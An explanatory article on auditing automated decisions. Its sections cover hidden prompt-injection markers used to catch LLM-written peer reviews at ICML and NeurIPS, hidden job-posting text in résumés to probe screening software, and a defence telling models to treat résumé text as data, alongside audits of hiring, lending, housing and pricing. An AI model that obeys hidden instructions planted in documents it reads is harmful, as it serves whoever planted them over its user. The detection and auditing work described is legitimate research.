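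Rao and colleagues avoid this by sharing the allowance across all the reviews, since most human reviews contain none of the citations and so use none of it. They count every match between the reviews and the full list of markers before looking at which marker belongs to which paper. If the total is no more than the permitted error rate times *W*, they can flag every review that contains its own paper's marker. If the total is higher, they first set aside the reviews and markers responsible for the most matches.

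To test this, they mixed 100 marked AI reviews into 10,022 reviews from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The older reviews contained about 320 chance matches with the list of citations, so the full set had about 420 matches. Dividing 420 by 109,989 gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the family-wise error rate. With the limit set at 1%, the method flagged all 100 AI reviews and none of the others.

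The opening phrases did much worse. With only 1,200 of them, a 1% limit allows 12 matches, and the method had to set aside so many reviews that it caught 6% of the AI ones. The method needs a large set of possible markers to have much statistical power, the probability of detecting an effect that exists. It falsely flagged no reviews with any of the markers, either in this test or in one with 28,028 reviews from 2024.

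### The 2026 ICML conference

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used the method on its own reviewers in 2026. The organisers took action only against reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs at all. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers built a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, drew two at random for each paper and hid an instruction to use both in the review. The chance of drawing any particular pair is below one in ten billion. In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most of the models they tested complied more than 80% of the time.

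The organisers flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1% of all reviews. They put the probability of at least one false flag at 0.0001. This is much higher than one in ten billion because it covers all the reviews together, and because a review with several of the phrases contains several possible pairs. A person also checked every flagged review, since the mathematical guarantee holds only if people don't see the marker, and a reviewer who had noticed the hidden text might quote the phrases to report it. The conference rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the flagged reviewers.

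Agarwal and colleagues say the method may catch only "the most egregious and careless uses", such as pasting a chatbot's output straight into the review form. The hidden instructions were publicly known for almost the whole review period, so reviewers could easily have worked around them.

An anonymous survey afterwards also suggests that many users escaped detection. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.5% of responding reviewers under the ban said they had used an LLM anyway. Reviewers' registered preferences indicate that at most about 12,000 were under the ban, so the 506 whom the organisers caught were at least 4% of them. The gap between 4% and 22.5% doesn't measure how often the markers failed, because a reviewer who asked a chatbot to explain a difficult proof and then wrote the review unaided broke the rule, but the marker could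 not have appeared in that review. Reviewers who answered the survey may also differ from those who didn't.

Kim and colleagues also used Pangram, which judges from the text itself whether it is AI-written. It estimated that only 52% of reviews under the ban were human-written. Kim and colleagues cite research in which such detectors often classed human reviews as AI-written when an LLM had only polished them. Markers catch far fewer people than these detectors do, but give much firmer evidence about each one.

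### The dispute at NeurIPS

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), another large AI conference, hid instructions in its papers the same year. Its rules forbid reviewers to upload papers to chatbots, because this breaches confidentiality, but let them use chatbots for background research. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that several reviewers objected publicly. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, wrote that a trap that presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Sara Atito of the University of Surrey called hidden prompts a poor mechanism that puts too much blame on reviewers and does not address the larger problems of peer review.

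Auer's experience also shows that people may find the hidden text and misread its purpose. He sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, which made some of the instructions visible. He initially rejected one paper because he thought its authors had planted them to cheat, but reversed this after finding hidden instructions in a second paper and reading about them online. The organisers told reviewers who wrote in not to penalise the papers, but other reviewers may have rejected papers without asking. In a hiring audit, a recruiter who saw the hidden text could likewise suspect cheating and reject the invented applicant.

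Nihar Shah, who co-wrote the 2025 paper and led the ICML effort, defended the approach as "viable and feasible" and said researchers overwhelmingly supported it. The NeurIPS version may protect reviewers from false flags less well than the ICML one did. Atito found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed, and one of the telltale phrases, according to The Transmitter, is "The claims of the paper", which a human reviewer could easily write. If the organisers used the same few phrases for every paper instead of drawing them at random, the guarantee would not apply. They declined to give details, saying that doing so would make the method less effective.

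### When the reply is only yes or no

Rejection emails are often templates with no room for a marker, so an audit of hiring normally has to use a selection probe. *The Prevalence and Consequences of Algorithms in Hiring*, from the Mack Institute at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, outlines one such field experiment. The researchers would apply to thousands of jobs and embed the job posting in half of the résumés, in text that software can read but people cannot see. If screening tools favour résumés that closely match the posting, these applications should get more callbacks. The researchers would also vary the applicants' race and gender to test whether the effect differs between groups. They do not appear to have published any results.

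With random assignment, a lasting difference in callbacks would have to come from the hidden posting. But the difference is an average over all employers, including those that don't use software to screen. If 30% of employers use a tool that reads the hidden text, and it raises their callback rate from 10% to 15%, the overall rate rises only to 11.5%. Distinguishing that increase from chance takes a great many applications. Even a clear result would show only that some employers use such tools, not which ones. To test one employer, the auditor would have to send it many applications, and a small firm may not have enough vacancies.

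The hidden text could also hurt an application. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, and found hidden text in about 1%. In more than 90% of those, the hidden text was only extra material, such as lists of skills, rather than instructions to a model. hireEZ now runs two hidden-text detectors in its live systems, and such detectors would probably treat an auditor's hidden job posting as an attempt to cheat.

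A fall in callbacks would still be evidence of software, provided no person saw the hidden text, so an auditor should look for a difference in either direction. But if some employers' tools reward the posting and others penalise it, the two effects cancel in the average, much as opposite kinds of discrimination could cancel in HUD's net measure for housing. A third group of résumés with irrelevant hidden text would help separate the effect of the posting from the effect of hidden text in general.

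A selection probe that raises callbacks shows that software affected the outcome, but not that software decided it. The software may not have been an LLM or any other tool that scores applicants. A recruiter may search a database of applications for a particular skill and read whatever comes up. Hidden text naming that skill would bring up the application, and the recruiter would then make the decision. Zhang and colleagues found hidden keywords in résumés from as early as 2019, before screening by LLM was common.

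### What a failed probe shows

A marker in a reply is very strong evidence that a machine wrote it, but a missing marker is much weaker evidence that a person did. Suppose an auditor thinks a person and an LLM are equally likely to have written a reply, and the marker appears in 80% of LLM replies and practically never in a person's. Out of 200 such replies, 100 come from people, all without the marker, and 100 come from LLMs, 20 of them without it. A reply without the marker therefore still has a 20 in 120 chance, or about 17%, of having come from an LLM.

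Whether repeating the test helps depends on why the marker fails to appear. If a model ignores the instruction at random one time in five, each further failure is new evidence. But the 80% could also mean that four systems in five always follow the instruction and the fifth always strips out hidden text, in which case a second failure adds nothing to the first.

| Replies in a row without the marker | Chance of an LLM if failures are random | Chance of an LLM if the same systems always fail |
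|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 17% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 17% |

Real systems probably fall somewhere in between, but consistent failures are a serious problem. Gemini's near-total failure with the symbol font came from how it read the file, so testing a hundred more papers in that font would have made little difference. Sending the same probe to fifty employers has this weakness too if they all use one supplier's tool. An auditor learns more by changing how the text is hidden than by repeating the same test.

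The 80% also comes from general-purpose models that the ICML organisers tested on research papers. Nobody has published a comparable figure for commercial hiring tools, whose makers have more reason to defend against hidden text. If the catch rate were 30%, a single failure would leave a 41% chance that an LLM was used. In the worst case, the catch rate is zero. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) describes a defence that passes the résumé to the model as data and tells the model not to treat anything in it as an instruction. This alone stopped every hidden instruction in the tests. A marker request would always fail against a screener like that, so its failure would be no evidence. Unless the screener also removes text that a person can't see, a hidden job posting might still have an effect, because it works as extra content rather than an instruction.

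### Guessing which model is screening

An auditor who already has good evidence that an LLM is reading applications may want to know which model it is. Models rate some writing styles higher than others, so the auditor could send cover letters written by different models and infer the screening model from which ones succeed. These letters contain nothing hidden from a human reader.

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) measured these preferences in a simulation. For each of ten jobs, eleven models each wrote cover letters for 50 candidates, and nine of those models scored the 5,500 letters from 1 to 10. The evaluators mostly favored the same writers. When they saw only the letters, the average correlation between two evaluators' rankings of the writers was 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement. Letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash did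 best overall, so an auditor whose Gemini letters succeeded would have learned little about which evaluator was reading them. The most successful letter would have identified the evaluator if every evaluator had strongly preferred its own writing.

Real employers usually see a CV too. When Pagan and colleagues added one, the correlation fell to 0.27. Evaluators that disagree are easier for an auditor to tell apart, but the preferences also shrank. The best-liked writer's average advantage fell from 0.45 points to 0.12. The strongest preference for a model's own letters was 0.22 points, for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially none. An evaluator's score for the same application could vary by about half a point between runs, and an outside auditor sees only whether the applicant got a callback.

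Pagan and colleagues cite an earlier study by Xu and colleagues in which models preferred résumés they had written to human-written ones 67% to 82% of the time. This effect is much larger, but LLMs also tend to prefer AI-written text in general, so it does not clearly identify a particular model.

The preferences may not even show that a model is reading. Measurable features of the writing explained nearly all of them. When evaluators saw only the letters, the feature that mattered most was how closely the letter matched the job advertisement, which a human recruiter might well reward too. Suppliers also replace their models, so a table of preferences measured in the autumn could be out of date by spring. An auditor who sees only callbacks probably could not narrow down which model was used, though someone who could see the scores and run thousands of trials might.

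## Changing one attribute at a time to find what drives a decision

An auditor who can't tell which model reads an application can still find out what affects the decision. The simplest way is to send two applications that differ in one respect. A woman over 55 did this with iTutorGroup, which hired people in the US to teach English online to students in China. K-12 Dive reports that she applied with her real date of birth and the company rejected her immediately. About a day later she sent the same application with a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview.

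She complained to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law. The EEOC sued iTutorGroup in May 2022, alleging that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, which would have been a knock-out rule. iTutorGroup denied this but settled. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc* records that the company paid $365,000 to a group of more than 200 rejected applicants and agreed not to ask for a date of birth before making a job offer. The law firm Seyfarth points out in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) that rejecting people by date of birth doesn't require artificial intelligence, although some press reports called this the EEOC's first case about artificial intelligence in hiring.

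### What two applications can prove

If software applies a fixed rule, two applications that differ only in date of birth can be nearly conclusive, because a different answer must come from that change. The main doubt is whether something else changed during the day between the applications. For instance, the company might have run short of tutors. A third application with the original date of birth would help, because few other explanations fit a rejection, then an interview, then another rejection.

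Getting the same answer to both applications would not have cleared the company, because the alleged rule would have rejected a 62-year-old woman whether she gave her real age or claimed to be 57.

A pair is much weaker evidence when the decision depends on a noisy score, such as one that varies with the other applicants that week. Suppose every application has the same chance *p* of an interview, whatever the applicant's age. The probability that the older version fails and the younger one succeeds is then (1 − *p*) × *p*. If a rule rejects all older applicants and gives younger ones a chance *p*, the same result has probability *p*, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the rule is 1 ÷ (1 − *p*).

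If 95% of applications normally lead to an interview, the ratio is 20. If only 10% do, it is 1.1, and the pair provides almost no evidence because the older applicant would probably have been rejected anyway. A small penalty for age is even harder to detect. If being older lowers the chance of an interview from 10% to 8%, about 83% of pairs end in two rejections, 9% favour the younger applicant and 7% favour the older one.

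### Varying several attributes together

A pair also tests an attribute for only one kind of applicant. A postcode that makes no difference to a graduate might matter a great deal to someone without a degree. A factorial design covers both cases by varying several attributes independently of each other. Three attributes with two values each make eight kinds of application. Suppose an auditor sends 100 of each kind to similar vacancies, with these invented results:

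| Education | Employment gap | Postcode | Callbacks per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | None | North | 30 |
| Degree | None | South | 30 |
| Degree | One year | North | 22 |
| Degree | One year | South | 22 |
| No degree | None | North | 24 |
| No degree | None | South | 12 |
| No degree | One year | North | 16 |
| No degree | One year | South | 4 |

The main effect of an attribute is the average difference it makes across all combinations of the other attributes. The four rows with a degree average 26 callbacks and the four without average 14, so the main effect of a degree is 12 percentage points. Having no gap adds 8 points (24 against 16), and a North postcode adds 6 (23 against 17).

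That last figure doesn't describe any applicant in the table, because a South postcode makes no difference for graduates and lowers the result by 12 points for everyone else. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one attribute depends on another. Its size here is the difference between the two effects, 12 points. An auditor who tested postcodes only on graduates would conclude that postcode doesn't matter.

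The design also needs fewer applications than separate experiments would, because all 800 contribute to every main effect. Three separate experiments of the same precision, each comparing 400 applications with 400 others, would need 2,400 applications, or 1,600 if they shared a baseline group. With these numbers, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is about 2.8 points for a main effect but 5.7 for the interaction, so measuring the interaction as precisely as a main effect would take four times as many applications.

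Ten attributes with two possible values each make 1,024 combinations, but an auditor doesn't have to send them all. Large résumé studies draw attributes at random for each application, which keeps the attributes independent. If most applicants without degrees also had a South postcode, it would be difficult to separate the effect of the degree from that of the postcode.

### Finding a cut-off

Once an auditor knows that age matters, they can find the cut-off by roughly halving the range of possible ages with each application. Suppose the alleged iTutorGroup rule is in force, and a 40-year-old woman has passed and a 70-year-old woman has failed. An application at 55 fails, so the cut-off is above 40 and no higher than 55. Applications at 47, 51, 53 and 54 then all pass, which puts the cut-off at 55. This takes five applications, whereas going up one year at a time from 40 would take 15.

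The same search with male applicants would find a cut-off of 60. Age and sex therefore interact, and an auditor who tested only male applicants would have missed the rejection of women aged 55 to 59.

Halving the range works only if every answer is reliable. If a man of 55 is rejected for an unrelated reason, the search moves to younger ages and never gets back to 60. When decisions are noisy, it is safer to test a series of ages, send several applications at each, and look for a drop in the success rate. This takes more applications, but it can also reveal a gradual decline or a second cut-off for young applicants, both of which the faster search could miss.

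### Direct use and influence through a proxy

iTutorGroup's software allegedly used age directly. Removing the question about date of birth would stop that, but a screening tool could still respond to the year in which an applicant graduated. The graduation year would then be a proxy, an input that stands in for another trait. An auditor who changed the date of birth and left the graduation year alone would miss this. Changing both would capture the combined effect of age, but not show which of the two inputs mattered.

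Adler, Falk and colleagues (2017), in *Auditing black-box models for indirect influence*, give the example of redlining, in which US lenders left race out of their decisions but used zip codes closely linked to it. Their method measures this kind of indirect influence by altering the data until a trait such as race can't be worked out from the other inputs, then checking how much worse the model performs.

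A small invented example shows how the alteration works. Three loan applicants from one racial group earn $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000, and three from another earn $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000. The method matches people by their rank within their own group and moves each pair to the midpoint, so that both groups now earn $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000. Income no longer gives any clue to race, but the higher earners in each group still rank above the lower earners. (With more than two groups, the method uses the median at each rank.) The auditor does the same to every other input and runs the original model, without retraining it, on the altered data:

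indirect influence = accuracy on the original data − accuracy on the altered data

The auditor can also replace accuracy with the share of the model's answers that stay the same, which doesn't require knowing who repaid a loan.

Adler and colleagues tested their method on artificial data in which a model used only one input, A, and a second input, B, was always twice A. Scrambling B alone made no difference, so a test of direct influence found none for B. To hide B, their method also had to alter A, and accuracy fell from 100% to 53%, barely better than guessing. B therefore had a large indirect influence on a model that never used it. For the same reason, a high indirect influence for race wouldn't prove that a lender uses income because of its link to race, since income may predict repayment equally well within each racial group. The method also alters one input at a time, so a combination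 of inputs may still reveal the trait.

To use this method, an auditor needs the model's inputs and outputs and the ability to run it on chosen inputs. Adler and colleagues lacked this access to COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. They had scores and some background details for 6,172 people in Florida, so they trained two models to imitate COMPAS and audited those instead. Both imitations matched its low, medium or high scores about 63% of the time. Hiding race cut accuracy by 24 percentage points in one and 6 in the other. Because two equally accurate imitations gave such different results, neither figure reliably measures how much race matters in COMPAS.

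A field auditor usually has even less to work with. The link between income and race depends on who applies, so the auditor would need records of many real applicants and would then have to submit altered versions of them all. Employers won't answer thousands of near-duplicates, and their answers are mostly yes or no. It is more realistic to combine a field audit, which can show that postcode affects the decision, with census data, which can show how postcode relates to race. Together they establish a route by which race can affect the outcome, but they don't show how much of any racial gap that route accounts for.

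### Upstart's prices for graduates of different colleges

Some online lenders are easier to test because they quote a price to anyone who fills in a form. For the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Educational Redlining* (2020), the US advocacy group requested quotes from Upstart, a lending platform whose software considers applicants' education. (US criminal law on false loan applications makes this riskier than sending an invented résumé.) The applicant was always a 24-year-old analyst in New York who earned $50,000 a year, had $5,000 in savings and wanted to refinance $30,000 of student loans. Only the college changed. The report highlights three quotes for a five-year loan:

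| College | Interest rate (APR) | Origination fee | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York University (NYU) | 16.34% | $1,231 | $42,288 |
| New Mexico State University | 19.23% | $1,862 | $44,011 |
| Howard University | 21.29% | $1,960 | $45,785 |

Howard is a historically Black university, and New Mexico State has a large share of Hispanic students. The Howard graduate would pay about $3,500 more than the NYU graduate. But on a three-year loan the gap was only $583, so its size depended heavily on which loan the group chose to highlight.

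Upstart's chief executive, Dave Girouard, dismissed the test in KPBS's *Graduates Of Historically Black Colleges May Be Paying More For Loans* (2020) as "anecdotal" and its applicants as "contrived". The objection that invented applicants are unrealistic is often raised against audits, but it is weaker here because the same invented applicant got different prices.

Upstart raised a more specific objection, described in a 2021 report by Relman Colfax, a law firm that later monitored its lending. Upstart said the group had requested 26 quotes over two and a half months, all using one real person's credit report. Both the credit report and Upstart's model had changed in that time, and the company attributed about half of the price differences to those changes. The advocacy group replied that the credit score had not changed in any relevant way during the period its report covered. It would have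 helped to settle this if the group had requested the Howard and NYU quotes within minutes of each other, along with a second NYU quote as a control to show how much prices moved by themselves. Even by Upstart's account, about half the gap remained, or roughly $1,750 in Howard's case.

The test is therefore good evidence that the college an applicant listed affected the price, but it could not show how. Upstart explained how in a letter to five senators, who published it with the U.S. Senate's *Use of Educational Data to Make Credit Determinations*. Its software replaced the college's name with numerical characteristics, mainly the average admission test score of incoming students. The model had no information about a college's racial make-up.

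An outsider could have looked for this by requesting quotes for colleges in order of their average test scores. The senators described eight groups of colleges. If those groups were fixed, the price should have stayed level within each group and changed at the boundaries. Upstart said the groups were dynamic and set by the model without manual cut-offs, so the boundaries might have moved during a long test. The outsider could then have compared quotes for historically Black colleges with quotes for other colleges that had the same average score, to see whether anything besides the score affected the price.

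Few such comparisons were possible among the colleges with the highest scores. Welbeck and Kaufman (2020), who worked for the advocacy group, looked up the 53 historically Black colleges with published averages. Only two were in the top half of Upstart's groups, and Howard had been the only one at the time of the original report. If attending a lower-scoring college raised a borrower's price, graduates of historically Black colleges would pay more on average, even though the model's inputs didn't identify which colleges were historically Black.

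Upstart told the senators that a college's test scores were less closely related to race than credit scores are. It estimated that Black applicants made up 18% of those from the lowest-scoring group of colleges and 11% of those from the highest. For credit scores, the corresponding figures were 25% and 8%. The comparison is fair, but by these estimates a college's test scores are still related to race.

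### What the monitor found

In December 2020 Upstart agreed with the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, that Relman Colfax would test the model with inside access. Upstart had already stopped grouping colleges by test scores and was using graduates' average income instead. It adjusted the income figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one minority group were equal, on average, to the rest.

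The final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), found no quantitative evidence that any input was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age. An input is a close proxy if its predictive value comes solely or largely from its correlation with a protected trait, so an input can correlate with race without being a close proxy for it. The monitor could not rule out that inputs combined inside the model to form a proxy. It also found that Black applicants were approved at lower rates, and the gap was large enough to require a search for a less discriminatory model. The monitor identified a likely candidate, but it and Upstart never agreed on how much accuracy a replacement could lose.

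These findings neither confirm nor refute the 2020 test, and the monitor took no position on it. The monitor examined a later model that treated colleges differently, and mainly compared outcomes for groups of real applicants, whereas the advocacy group had changed one input for one invented applicant. A lender could charge Howard graduates more and still show no large racial gap in prices overall, because few of its customers went to Howard.

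The use of education data is still disputed. Protect Borrowers' *This Was Always the Plan but Regulators Shouldn’t Accept It* describes a letter that the group and the Legal Defense Fund sent to a lenders' trade association, asking how its members managed the risk of discrimination in new student loan programmes. Outsiders can ask in a letter about inputs they could not vary themselves, but they depend on the lenders' willingness to answer.

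### A leasing agent that refused housing vouchers

An auditor comparing price quotes has to infer the reason for a difference, but a chatbot's reply may include it. Open Communities, a fair housing organisation in Illinois, investigated a chatbot after a complaint from Elizabeth Richardson, who had tried to rent an apartment in the Chicago suburb of Wheeling. Richardson uses a Housing Choice Voucher, a federal subsidy that helps people on low incomes pay rent. In September 2023 she and Open Communities sued the property manager, Harbor Group, and its software supplier, PERQ. They alleged that the chatbot, an automated leasing agent, identified voucher holders and told them that no vouchers were accepted.

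An auditor can easily test a rule like this by sending the same enquiry with and without a mention of a voucher, then repeating the test at other properties that use the software. If every enquiry that mentions a voucher gets the same refusal and no other enquiry does, a handful of conversations is strong evidence of a fixed rule, much as two applications were in the iTutorGroup case.

Linking the refusals to race is harder, because the alleged rule used voucher status directly and race could affect the outcome only through it. The Daily Northwestern's *Open Communities lawsuit alleges racial, income-based housing discrimination* (2023) cites Open Communities' figure that 78% of voucher recipients in Illinois are Black. To measure the racial disparity in refusals, an auditor would also need the share of Black people among everyone looking to rent those apartments.

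The defendants settled without admitting wrongdoing. They agreed not to reject applicants solely because of their source of income, and to let Open Communities monitor them for two years. According to Evanston Now's *Fair housing group wins voucher discrimination settlement*, PERQ promised not to supply leasing agents that unlawfully turn away voucher holders, and Open Communities would help write the new replies. A tester who checked only the chat would now see an acceptable answer even if leasing staff later rejected voucher holders, so some testers would have to continue to an application.

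## Test accounts and volunteer data on personalised platforms

A tester can usually ask a leasing chatbot the same question twice without the first conversation affecting the second. Shopping sites and social networks, however, record each account's activity and use it to choose what to show next. If a tester searches for a hotel in Miami, changes the age on their profile and searches again, the results may differ because of the new age, the earlier search, or a room that sold in the meantime.

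Platforms also experiment on their users through A/B tests, in which a company randomly splits users into groups, often called buckets, and shows each group a different version of the site. Two people can then see different prices for reasons unrelated to either of them. An auditor therefore needs to run several accounts at the same time and measure how much results differ between identical accounts.

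### Building a sock puppet audit

In *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, Hannak, Soeller and colleagues (2014) tested ten large US retailers and six travel sites. In one experiment, they used sock puppets to find out whether travel sites respond to a customer's past clicks or bookings.

The researchers opened six accounts on each site and gave four of them a history. Every night for a week, one account clicked on the cheapest result of a search, one clicked on the most expensive, one booked the cheapest and one booked the most expensive. The cheapest rooms booked averaged $108 a night and the most expensive averaged $329. None needed payment in advance, and the researchers later cancelled them all. The other two accounts didn't click on or book anything and served as a control pair.

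A program then ran the same 20 searches from all six accounts, sending each search from every account at the same time so that a sold-out room would affect them all. The accounts used different internet addresses from a single block in Boston, so a site that adjusts prices by location would treat them alike. The researchers also sent each site's searches to one fixed server address, because a large site's data centres can briefly show different prices.

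The last step is to compare the accounts:

effect of the history = difference between an account with the history and one without − difference within the control pair

Suppose the two idle accounts see different prices for 2% of hotels, while an idle account and the one that booked expensive rooms see different prices for 7%. The extra 5 percentage points are evidence that booking history affects prices, but the auditor can't tell which of the differing prices it caused. In the real experiment, Priceline ordered hotels very differently for the accounts that had chosen cheap rooms, but the order had no clear relation to price.

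Test accounts can also affect what they measure. *Observing Algorithmic Marketplaces In-the-Wild* (Chen and Wilson, 2017) describes an audit of Uber's surge pricing, which raises fares when demand exceeds the supply of cars. The researchers ran 43 copies of the Uber app with false locations, spread in a grid over midtown Manhattan and later San Francisco. If Uber had counted these as waiting passengers, the audit might have raised the fares it was recording. To check for this before starting, the researchers put all 43 in one remote spot late at night for an hour. They repeated the test in many places, and fares never surged.

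### The control pair that did not match

The control pairs exposed an A/B test on Expedia. To test whether a customer's operating system affected the results, Hannak and colleagues compared accounts that appeared to use Windows 7, Windows XP, Linux and a Mac, with a second, supposedly identical Windows 7 account as the control. They compared each pair of hotel lists by dividing the number of hotels in both lists by the number in either, so identical lists score 1. The first Windows 7 account scored about 0.9 against the other three systems, but the control scored only about 0.4 against every other account, including the first Windows 7 one.

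Accounts from unrelated experiments matched each other perfectly. The researchers suspected that Expedia used a cookie, a small file that lets a site recognise a browser, to assign each visitor to a bucket. They checked this with an account that deleted its cookies after every search. Its results switched between three versions, matching one 62% of the time, another 21% and the third 9%, with 7% matching none. Two of the three versions put more expensive hotels near the top, although the price of any given hotel stayed the same. Expedia confirmed that it tested extensively on its users.

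A single control pair gives limited protection against buckets. At those frequencies, there is about a 19% chance that both members of the pair land in one bucket and the account under test lands in another. The auditor would then see no noise within the pair and a clear difference in the test account, and would wrongly attribute that difference to the operating system. Using more accounts would help, but repeating the searches wouldn't, because the accounts stayed in their buckets for weeks.

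In the study, Cheaptickets and Orbitz, both owned by one company, charged logged-in customers an average of $12 less on about 5% of hotels. The sites labelled these as members' prices and the company confirmed them, so the method had detected a real difference. Travelocity seemed to take about $15 off a similar share of hotels for people using Apple's mobile browser. That result rests on one account for each browser, with no label or confirmation, and a test group that Travelocity rarely used could also explain it.

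### AdFisher and the permutation test

*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014) used many more accounts and assigned treatments at random. Its program, AdFisher, opened 1,000 fresh browsers in batches of ten. It set the gender on Google's ad preferences page to female in half of each batch and male in the other half. All the browsers then visited websites about jobs and collected the ads Google showed on the *Times of India* site. Random assignment should spread any hidden buckets about evenly between the two groups.

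AdFisher uses a permutation test, which is easiest to follow with a few accounts. Suppose an auditor randomly sets four accounts to male and four to female, and counts how often each sees a certain ad:

| Setting | Times each account saw the ad | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 9, 7, 6, 3 | 25 |
| Female | 4, 2, 1, 0 | 7 |

If the setting made no difference, each account would have seen the ad just as often with the other label. The auditor can therefore reassign the labels in every possible way and see how unusual the real result is. There are 70 ways to choose which four accounts are "male". Only the real assignment and the one that swaps the male account with 3 views for the female account with 4 give the male group 25 or more views. The p-value is 2 ÷ 70, or 2.9%. An auditor equally interested in an excess among women must also count the two equally lopsided results in that direction,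 which raises the p-value to 5.7%.

Many standard tests assume that the accounts are independent, but accounts that draw ads from the same advertisers' budgets probably aren't, since an ad shown to one may leave less money to show it to others. The permutation test doesn't need that assumption, because it relies only on the random assignment. AdFisher also swaps labels only within a batch, so it never compares browsers run on different days.

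Among tens of thousands of ads, some will always seem to favour one group by chance. Datta and colleagues therefore trained a program on the ads shown to 900 browsers to predict whether each browser was set to male or female, then tested it on the other 100. Its predictions were correct 93% of the time. Almost none of a million random relabellings of the browsers did as well, and the p-value was below 0.00005 even after correcting for the team's other gender experiments.

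The difference came mostly from one career coaching service that advertised jobs paying over $200,000. Its ads appeared 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group. When the researchers repeated the May experiment in July 2014, they found no significant difference. The coaching ads had fallen from 2,170 appearances to 48. All 48 went to male accounts, but that was too few to be conclusive. The May result is strong evidence that the gender setting affected those ads, but weak evidence about Google's advertising in general.

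It also doesn't show who was responsible. The coaching service might have asked Google to show its ads to men, or Google's software might have predicted that men would click on them. Researchers can't tell which happened just from the ads an account receives.

### The Instacart test

Volunteers can take the place of invented accounts. For *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), the think tank Groundwork Collaborative worked with Consumer Reports and the journalism organisation More Perfect Union to test Instacart, a US grocery delivery and pick-up service. In September 2025 they ran five tests, each at one Safeway or Target store. Most of the volunteers joined a video call, selected the same store, put the same 18 to 20 items in their carts at the same time and sent in screenshots. They did not buy anything. Of the 437 people who took part, 193 sent complete and correct data.

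About three-quarters of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, with a maximum gap of 23%. One basket at a Seattle Safeway cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, depending on the shopper. Everyone shopped at the same time, so changes in stock or a new sale can't easily explain the gaps.

Across the five tests, basket totals varied by about 7%. The investigators estimated that this could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. This estimate assumes the household keeps getting the high prices. If the assignment were random and changed from time to time, the household would sometimes get the low ones.

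In a 2026 presentation also called *Same Cart Different Price*, Gardner and Gedye, from two of the partner organisations, describe the tests as controlled experiments. The investigators controlled the store, the time and the basket, but did not vary anything about the shoppers. The tests therefore show that prices differed, but not whether this was because of who was shopping.

The investigators asked participants about their age, race, gender and income, and in the Target tests about past use of Instacart. None of these was associated with a meaningful difference in price. Instacart said that it assigned customers to price tests at random, by product category and location, and used no personal or demographic data, although brands might use data on behaviour to choose discounts. The results fit random price experiments better than personal pricing. But a sample of 193 people could miss a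 small effect, and Instacart could have used information that the survey didn't ask about.

The prices offer a little evidence on whether Instacart assigned them randomly or personally. At each store, nearly all the shoppers fell into a handful of groups whose members saw identical prices for everything. A Target in Saint Paul, Minnesota, had seven such groups. If Instacart had drawn a separate price for each category, a basket of that size should have produced many more combinations, so a single assignment probably covered much of the basket. That assignment could have been either random or personal. But one shopper with the cheapest basket saw the highest prices for peanut butter and carrots, which would be odd if Instacart were simply charging people what it thought they could afford.

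A better test would give each volunteer two new accounts with the same details. If one person's two accounts got different prices as often as strangers' accounts did, those details would not be determining the price. But new accounts have no shopping history, so testing whether history affects prices would require a second experiment that assigned histories at random, as Hannak and colleagues could have done with their hotel bookings.

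Instacart ended the tests on 22 December 2025, as the Associated Press reported in *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). The company had by then acknowledged the price experiments, but the main evidence for its claim that the assignment was random is still its own statement.

### Separating the advertiser's choices from the platform's

In the AdFisher experiment, outsiders could not tell whether the advertiser or Google had favoured men. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) removed that doubt in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* by buying the ads themselves. An advertiser chooses a target audience, and the platform then decides who in that audience sees the ad. Because the researchers chose the audience, they knew it contained roughly equal numbers of men and women.

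An ad might still reach more men because more men were online that day, or because other advertisers were paying more to reach women. The researchers therefore ran two job ads at the same time for the same audience, so that these factors would affect both. They also chose jobs that needed similar qualifications but employed different proportions of men and women. One pair advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, and at Instacart, where more than half were women. If Facebook showed the Instacart ad to relatively more women, neither the targeting nor the qualifications could easily explain it.

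LinkedIn doesn't tell advertisers the sex of the people who saw an ad, but it does report their county. The researchers used North Carolina's voter records to build an audience of men from half of the state's counties and women from the other half, so the county revealed the sex. In one test, the Domino's ad appeared 241 times to men and 233 times to women, and the Instacart ad 194 times to men and 232 times to women. They compared the two shares of women using a z-score:

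z = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) ÷ √[*s*(1 − *s*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

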